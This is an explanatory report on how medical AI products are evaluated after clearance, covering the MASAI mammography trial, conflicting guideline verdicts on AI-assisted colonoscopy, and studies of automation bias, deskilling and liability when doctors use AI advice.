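After clearance, a vendor still has to convince the people who will use, recommend and pay for the product. Doctors mostly want to know whether the software is accurate on patients like theirs. The panels that write clinical guidelines ask whether it helps patients live longer or avoid serious illness. Screening programmes and hospital buyers also ask what that benefit costs.

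### The order of evidence

Evidence for a diagnostic product usually builds up in five steps. The later ones tend to take longer and cost more.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who mainly asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | The software gives the right answer on past patients' data | Regulators, and hospitals that test it on their own records |
| Accuracy in live use | It still does so with ordinary staff, equipment and patients | Doctors |
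| Changed decisions | Doctors refer, treat or follow up patients differently because of it | Doctors and hospital managers |
| Better patient outcomes | Fewer patients die or become seriously ill | Guideline panels and screening committees |
| Acceptable cost | The benefit is worth the money and staff time | Screening committees, public payers and hospital buyers |

A good result at one stage of testing is often weaker at the next. In reader studies of mammograms, AI had a pooled area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. But AI performed only about as well as radiologists when researchers compared it with the radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in screening programmes.

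The Kenyan trial that Ranji described showed changed decisions but did not show better outcomes. According to epocrates, it covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. It counted treatment failures within 14 days. Many primary care patients probably recover in that time whatever the clinician decides, which makes any benefit from better advice hard to detect.

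Hospitals often adopt AI tools without checking their accuracy. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* advises buyers to ask whether they can check a vendor's claims on their own patients, because otherwise they depend on the vendor's promises. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) cites a study led by Paige Nong in which about 65% of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools and two-thirds of those had assessed their accuracy. Roughly one US hospital in five was therefore using such tools without having assessed them. Many of these tools predict events such as a patient's deterioration rather than diagnose disease, but the same hospitals buy diagnostic software.

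In April 2026, the computer scientists Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody knows whether most medical AI improves patients' health. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they say that most studies measure how well an algorithm performs on old or tightly controlled data, and that research funding may reward novelty and high scores more than careful tests of clinical effect. They call for more randomised and prospective trials, measures that matter to patients, monitoring after installation, and stricter standards for reporting and regulation. ICT&health reports that Wiens objects mainly to adoption based on assumption and is not asking anyone to slow innovation.

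If a vendor's software saves staff time, a buyer may accept proof that patients do no worse, rather than requiring proof that they do better.

### How accurate do doctors and the public want AI to be?

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire sent in spring 2025 to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. The questionnaire described three tasks: judging the urgency of chest pain, judging the urgency of a sore throat, and detecting a heart attack on a heart tracing. For each task, respondents saw the accuracy of current human care and were asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

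In the chest pain example, a nurse correctly referred 84 of 100 true emergencies. Doctors wanted an AI to refer at least 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also referred 66 of every 100 patients who did not need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. Both groups also wanted the AI to be more accurate than humans on the other two tasks.

Suppose an AI correctly refers 90% of emergencies and makes no more unnecessary referrals than the nurse. Among 1,000 emergencies, it would catch 60 that the nurse would have missed, yet it would fail both groups' standards. It is also impossible to prove that an AI meets the public's standard, because no finite test can show that software never misses a case. Rasmus Arvidsson, who led the survey, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could avoid missing any serious disease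 by declaring everyone sick, but it would then be useless.

An earlier, much smaller poll found the same double standard. In 2022, 44 staff at a Danish radiology department said they would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee osteoarthritis but only 6.8% of AI reports, according to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* There may be good reason to be stricter with software, because a fault in a widely sold product can affect patients at every site that uses it, while a careless doctor harms that doctor's own patients.

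Only about 225 doctors and 155 members of the public answered the Swedish survey, response rates of 45% and 31%. They did not have to weigh the AI's mistakes against a waiting list or staff shortage. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even modestly accurate software can be worth having if it eases workloads or gives more people access to care. Requiring AI to outperform doctors may be reasonable for an autonomous product, but it is a poor test of one meant mainly to save work.

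### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for AI in a screening programme comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

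In MASAI, the software, Transpara version 1.7, gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because a radiologist read every exam, MASAI did not test an autonomous system.

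This rule explains nearly all of the 44% reduction in reading work. About 90% of the exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings per 100 exams (90 exams read once and 10 read twice) instead of 200, or 45% fewer. A programme that already uses one radiologist per exam could not save work this way.

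Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these with the trial's earlier results on cancer detection. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
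|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, number | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51% for the 29% increase in cancers found at screening, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity also rose by a statistically significant amount, with no loss of specificity.

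### Can the 12% fall in interval cancers be told from chance?

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, those found between screenings, although many reports highlighted a 12% reduction. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

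MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it only had to rule out that AI increased interval cancers by more than a preset margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, with AI versus without, therefore had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed on its main outcome.

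The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 large or locally advanced ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. None of these differences is big enough to rule out chance. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that AI-supported screening "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings, but these numbers can't establish that. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports.

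Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of 100,000 women yields fewer than 200 cases. With 10,000 women, the researchers would have expected about eight cases in one group and nine in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, they would have needed almost 1.2 million women. They also had to wait two years after screening for the cancers to appear, and published the main result nearly five years after the first woman joined.

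The rise in sensitivity in MASAI also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so extra cancers could be ones that standard reading would have caught at the next screening, or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

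Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have troubled the patient. That is plausible, but harmless, slow-growing cancers are also often small and confined to the breast. The next screening round should help show which explanation is right, because if AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group.

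### Which screening programmes have adopted AI?

Many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported reading by the time the final result appeared, and others were expected to follow, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lång says the software is easy to introduce, since a region mainly has to connect it to its existing computer systems. With breast radiologists in short supply, the earlier evidence that AI cut reading work without reducing cancer detection seems to have been enough for these regions.

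Danish screening also uses AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after its introduction, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by 33.5%. In Germany, the PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women were called back with AI. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for part of the gains. But both cover ordinary practice on a large scale, and their results agree with MASAI's.

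Germany's screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vendors there can offer better detection, but they cannot save work by removing a reader, as MASAI did, until the rule changes. England chose to run its own trial, EDITH, before adopting AI. The UK government announced the trial in February 2025 and planned to involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

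Lång's team has yet to provide much of what a cautious screening programme would want. Allegretto says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round and the long-term rate of advanced cancers, and is working on cost-effectiveness. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Lång says that favourable results from such studies could make a strong case for widespread use. Jessie Gommers, the paper's first author, says in the same article that the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

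Some evidence supports going further. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI plus one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone was also non-inferior to two radiologists. But the AI and the radiologists all read the same women's exams, so the study could not show what would happen to women whose mammograms no radiologist had seen.

### Colonoscopy: the same trials, three verdicts

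AI for colonoscopy has been tested in far more randomised trials than AI for mammography, but has been less well received. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, which are small growths. The software highlights possible polyps on the video as the doctor works. Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

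Topol counts 44 randomised trials in favour of this software. Across them, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from about 37% to 45%, but none measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of colorectal cancer. A more recent review, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), includes 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients.

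Guideline panels therefore relied on a computer model that simulated ten years of follow-up for 100,000 people in their sixties. These figures come from *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
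| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer AI prevented. The extra follow-up is nearly certain, but the model's results are also consistent with AI preventing no cancers.

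Three panels reached different conclusions from this evidence. A *BMJ* panel made a weak recommendation against routine use in March 2025 (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). It expected the burden to affect many patients and the benefit to be small and uncertain. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6, because most of its panel thought well-informed patients would accept more follow-up for a chance of avoiding cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against.

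Larry Kim, a Denver gastroenterologist who was then AGA's president-elect, told The Hospitalist (2025) that when the evidence of benefit is uncertain, "underlying values are critical". Kim's practice used the GI Genius system at its affiliated hospitals but had so far chosen not to install it in its own endoscopy centres. The panels' three verdicts are discouraging for vendors after more than 40 trials. Another trial of the same kind would be unlikely to change any of them, because the panels already accept that the software helps doctors find more adenomas.

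Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (March 2026) lets hospitals use six products for four years while the companies gather more evidence. The health service pays for the products out of its core budget, but the companies must arrange funding for the research. They must report which types and sizes of adenoma doctors find, how patients' care changes, and how many patients develop cancer after a colonoscopy. NICE checks progress every year and can withdraw its permission.

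NICE judged each product separately and found too little evidence to fund four others for this use. Equivalence to a rival's product, which is often enough for FDA clearance, was not enough for NICE. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) likewise grouped the trials by product instead of averaging over all of them.

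The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2026) invited comments until 5 July on draft guidance that covers evidence from ordinary practice as well as trials, and how the interaction between humans and AI affects the results.

### Why finding more polyps may not prevent more cancers

Most of the additional adenomas are small. Polyps under 5 mm are less likely than large ones to become cancerous, and many would never do so in the patient's lifetime. Removing those polyps doesn't help the patient, but a patient with an adenoma may have to return for more colonoscopies. Doctors using AI also find more polyps of kinds that do not turn into cancer. In the trials that Bretthauer and colleagues reviewed, doctors found at least one of these in 34.0% of patients with AI, compared with 28.8% without it.

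The evidence on more dangerous growths is weaker. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.12 to 0.13, which could be chance. The share of patients with at least one advanced adenoma or advanced sessile serrated lesion (a flat polyp that is hard to see) rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. That difference was statistically significant, so the software may well help doctors find some of these growths. AGA wants more studies of them before it revises its position.

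The model also uses the observation that patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates later develop fewer cancers to estimate how many cancers finding extra adenomas would prevent. This is questionable because a doctor who finds many small adenomas is probably also careful in other ways, such as cleaning and inspecting the bowel thoroughly and removing polyps completely. Software that highlights small polyps can raise a mediocre doctor's detection rate without making that doctor equally careful, in which case cancers would fall by less than the model predicts.

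The benefit also seems to depend on the doctor performing the colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* was a German trial with 914 patients and ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,356 people in Taiwan whose doctors already had high detection rates. AI was non-inferior overall. Detection rose significantly only among patients with a positive stool test, mostly because doctors found more tiny adenomas, which led to more frequent follow-up.

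Less experienced doctors gain more from AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helped trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas, but did not increase their detection of advanced adenomas. A vendor might therefore do better selling to hospitals with many trainees than to expert centres, though buyers would have to consider whether doctors who rely on the software lose some of their skill.

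If AI reduced ten-year cancer rates from 82 to 71 per 10,000, a trial that measured cancers directly would need nearly 200,000 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming the reduction, about five times as many as in all 48 trials combined. NICE's plan to use routine data on cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy is more realistic, although four years may be too short to see a benefit modelled over ten.

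AI-supported mammography cut radiologists' work nearly in half, so a programme with too few radiologists had a reason to adopt it even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same. AI-assisted colonoscopy takes about half a minute longer than the standard procedure and leads to more follow-up appointments, so its value to a health system depends much more on whether it prevents cancer, which nobody has measured.

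### Does waiting for outcome trials cost lives?

Topol complains that when an imaging AI system works, every year of delay leaves some patients with a worse test. For mammography, he thinks the evidence is good enough to use three AI tools on every exam, partly because of the MASAI trial.

MASAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what a programme loses by waiting to adopt AI. Suppose a programme screens a million women a year, with two radiologists reading each exam. If it used AI and matched MASAI's results, it would find about 1,400 more cancers each year and save about 880,000 readings. It would also have about 210 fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 700 fewer to 280 more. Waiting therefore clearly takes up radiologists' time and probably delays some diagnoses. The number of lives lost is unknown, because MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

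For colonoscopy, the case against waiting is much weaker. American doctors perform more than 15 million colonoscopies a year. Crudely assuming that the model's central estimates applied to all of them, a year of AI use would prevent about 3,000 deaths over the following decade. But the estimate would range from 15,000 fewer deaths to 27,000 more, and about 950,000 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies. Where appointments are scarce, as in Britain, these follow-ups could delay diagnosis for patients who already have symptoms. Adopting the software too early could therefore also lead to deaths, and early adoption is hard to reverse, as Medicare's long-running payment for older mammography software showed.

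Another drawback of long trials is that vendors replace the software before researchers have finished counting cancers. On Norwegian screening data, version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. For interval cancers, the two versions were practically equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, so a programme could reasonably apply the trial's result to it. A version that gave fewer cancers the highest score would need new evidence.

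Programmes can introduce AI while they gather evidence about it. NICE's four-year scheme gives patients access and requires vendors to collect the missing data, but it has no randomised comparison group. A breast-screening programme that can't install AI everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which clinics receive it first, then compare interval cancers among women screened at the early and late clinics. If it screens a million women a year, it could take a little over a year to reach the 1.2 million needed to test for a 12% reduction, or somewhat longer because women at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. It would then have to follow them for two years, but the remaining clinics could install the software in the meantime.

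## Do doctors who use an AI system match its accuracy?

Doctors who use an AI system usually do not match its accuracy. In most of the recent experiments that tested doctors alone, doctors with an AI system, and the system alone, doctors did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system did by itself. A hospital that buys the software and leaves the final decision to a doctor therefore gets a smaller improvement than it would expect from the vendor's accuracy figures.

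The AI system's accuracy lead over doctors can shrink if the doctor never opens the tool, rejects its advice when it is right, or accepts its advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly.

### How much of the lead survives

In an example with invented figures, a doctor working alone diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients correctly and the software diagnoses 900. Both are right about 750 patients and both are wrong about 50. Only the software is right about another 150, and only the doctor is right about the last 50. The advice can therefore change the result for 200 patients:

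correct diagnoses = 800 + (150 × share of correct advice accepted) − (50 × share of wrong advice accepted)

| What the doctor does | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct diagnoses | Share of the lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the tool | 0% | 0% | 800 | 0% |
| Distrusts most advice | 30% | 10% | 840 | 40% |
| Weighs each piece of advice | 60% | 40% | 870 | 70% |
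| Does the same, but opens the tool for half the patients | 30% | 20% | 835 | 35% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 900 | 100% |
| Is very good at spotting mistakes | 90% | 10% | 930 | 130% |

Hospitals hope for the result in the last row when they ask doctors to review software's advice, but better software makes that result harder to achieve. Suppose an update raises the software's score to 970, so that only the doctor is right about 10 patients and only the software is right about 180. A doctor who accepts 60% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice would then diagnose 904 patients correctly, a gain of 34 compared with the software's gain of 70. To beat the software, even a doctor who caught all its mistakes could reject its correct advice for at most nine of the 180 patients.

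In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks before answering. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below CORA's own 87.5% (calculated from the paper's counts). When only CORA was right, the doctors switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases. When only the doctor was right, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases.

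The doctors therefore closed about 71% of the gap between their accuracy and CORA's. They would have scored 94% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or CORA had it. Some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that did so without CORA.

### Trials of language models

Early results suggested that doctors who use an AI system do not match its accuracy. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

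Newer trials have found clearer gains from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received AI advice either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues helps explain why. Each of its 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but not every physician used it. The 72 physicians with chat records sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Many asked one question, read the answer and left useful recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual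 plans and GPT-5.4's own advice.

Doctors who used AI scored well above those who did not, but this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. Doctors who choose to open a chatbot may differ in skill from those who don't, or may open it for different cases.

AI assistance can help a great deal when doctors know little about a disease. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians diagnosing rare diseases with the internet alone and with the internet plus a specialised model called RaDaR. Those with RaDaR were 21.44 percentage points more accurate. Of the 84 physicians who entered the trial, 76 completed it. A doctor who has never seen a disease probably has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion, so rare diseases may be a better market for an advisory product than common ones.

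### Doctors who disregard the software

Distrust of AI had a large effect in the Danish experiment by Huang and colleagues, which labelled equally accurate signals as either AI or a dipstick test. On average, the dipstick changed doctors' estimates of the chance of infection by 18.5 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 41% less.

Most of this gap came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% of doctors barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. If those doctors did not change their estimates at all, the others changed theirs by about 16 points for the AI and 20 for the dipstick. The doctors who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but they prescribed similarly to other doctors and provided care of similar quality. They were more likely to be sceptical of the tool and to worry that they could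 not see how it worked.

Doctors who did use the AI often misread its results. The AI and the dipstick test each had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a negative result was more informative than a positive one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. They also counted some evidence twice, because seeing both results moved them almost as much as two independent tests would have, even when the AI had already taken the dipstick into account.

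The AI tool was hypothetical and the doctors had no chance to get used to it, so familiarity might reduce the gap. Positive results also influenced doctors more when the stated accuracy was higher. But a vendor that raises its tool's sensitivity by a few points will gain little from the third of doctors who ignore the result, and would probably do better to explain the product to them.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

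Some experiments show severe automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

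A doctor who makes the same mistake as the software might have made it anyway. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without AI, so the software appears to have led them from a right answer to a wrong one only 12 times. Doctors and software often get the same cases wrong, which limits how many of the software's mistakes a reviewing doctor can catch.

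### Trust over five years: pulmonary embolism

Experiments usually last about an hour, but hospitals use software for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a large American health system where eight sites, between August 2019 and July 2022, adopted software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and begin several years before the software arrived.

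Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clot-detection software's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. When it found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout. The average number of these scans each radiologist read rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and patients' mortality hardly changed.

The fall in rejections shows that radiologists came to accept the software's findings more often, but not whether they were right to. Suppose 12 of every 100 positive findings are false. Radiologists who reject only those 12 are making no mistakes on these findings. If 25 of every 100 are false, radiologists who reject only 12 are accepting at least 13 false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that learning, automation bias or fear of being sued for a missed clot could explain the change. An independent panel could help decide between these explanations by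 reading a sample of flagged scans from each year without knowing what the radiologists had concluded.

Repeat scans give only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right, because few patients had them and clots can form or dissolve between scans. When a radiologist had rejected the software's positive finding and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%.

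Radiologists also varied widely around the average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the software's positive findings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Two patients at the same hospital could therefore benefit very differently from the same software.

This study is observational, so it cannot show that the software caused the changes that followed its arrival. The rise in scans per radiologist could have come from staffing changes or from doctors ordering more scans. The mix of patients also changed, as the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%. Ten such scans a month are a small part of most radiologists' work, so the increase does not mean their productivity doubled. The average time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours.

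The software could have reduced deaths even though mortality was stable. According to the paper, pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and less than 10% of treated ones. If the software helped radiologists find one extra clot in every 100 patients, overall mortality would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. With 42,000 patients in each period and 30-day mortality of 5%, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 points. Because the sites adopted the software at different times, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate its effects by comparing sites that had it with those that did not yet.

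### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who rely on software may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies began using AI to find polyps on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

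A drop of that size would cancel most of the benefit that trials attribute to the software. But the patients differed between the two periods, and something else may have changed too. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas did not fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

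| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, it was unclear whether the doctors kept the improvement afterwards. The experienced doctors' performance did not change measurably. Perhaps they had relied on the software too little to lose any skill. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because their confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

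The two studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and may have paid less attention when the expected markers did not appear. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a longer period and could readjust. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality measures when working independently, but it included only six doctors. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. A hospital can protect itself by continuing to measure how its doctors perform without the software, which would also show what to expect during an outage or after cancelling the contract.

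### Who is blamed when they disagree?

A doctor can be sued for rejecting correct advice or for accepting wrong advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the specialist follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to justify and document the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

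Suppose a clinic sees 100 such disagreements and four of the nodules are cancer. A doctor who always follows the tool orders 96 unnecessary biopsies, but few of those patients are likely to sue. A doctor who always overrides it avoids those biopsies but delays four diagnoses, and in each case the record shows that the software gave a warning. Fear of liability can therefore make a doctor accept positive findings even when most are wrong. The vendor's product gets more use as a result, but that use is not evidence that patients benefit.

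When the software misses a disease, following it is riskier for both patient and doctor than overriding it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Sara Gerke cites research on potential jurors that offers some hope to a doctor who followed the software, but mock jurors' sympathy does not amount to a legal defence. Malpractice insurers often insist on a physician's review, even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

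Toro-Tobon argues that requiring a clinician to approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who lack the time to check complex systems reliably. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such approval. In Chanda's experiment, doctors kept about two-thirds of their correct answers when the AI gave wrong advice, so their review had some value. But they had only a few questions to answer and no other work to do, and doctors in a busy clinic may catch fewer mistakes.

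### Which remedies might work?

Training doctors to use AI may not stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice available to one group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those with flawed advice did significantly worse. The newsletter AI-Rx gives scores of 84.9% for the group with sound advice and about 14 points less for the other.

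Wrong advice clearly still misled some physicians after the course. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent research suggests AI may help doctors more when they have been trained. Training on one product's typical mistakes might work better than a general course. Huang's results suggest that such training should explain how much a positive or negative result should change a diagnosis, and which other tests the software has already taken into account.

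Vendors can also show doctors the reasons for the software's advice, or how certain it is, but seeing the reasons sometimes leads doctors to worse decisions. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right, doctors who thought the sources supported it switched to its answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who did not. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, only 8 of 23 kept their answer if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. From these small numbers, it seems that a relevant-looking citation can lead a doctor to accept a claim it does not support. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment in which visual explanations did not prevent harm from biased advice.

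To match an AI system's accuracy, doctors may need a way to check its work. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians misplaced their trust less often with a system whose tool use they could verify than with one that only reasoned. Showing doctors the system's confidence could also help, provided that confidence is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong.

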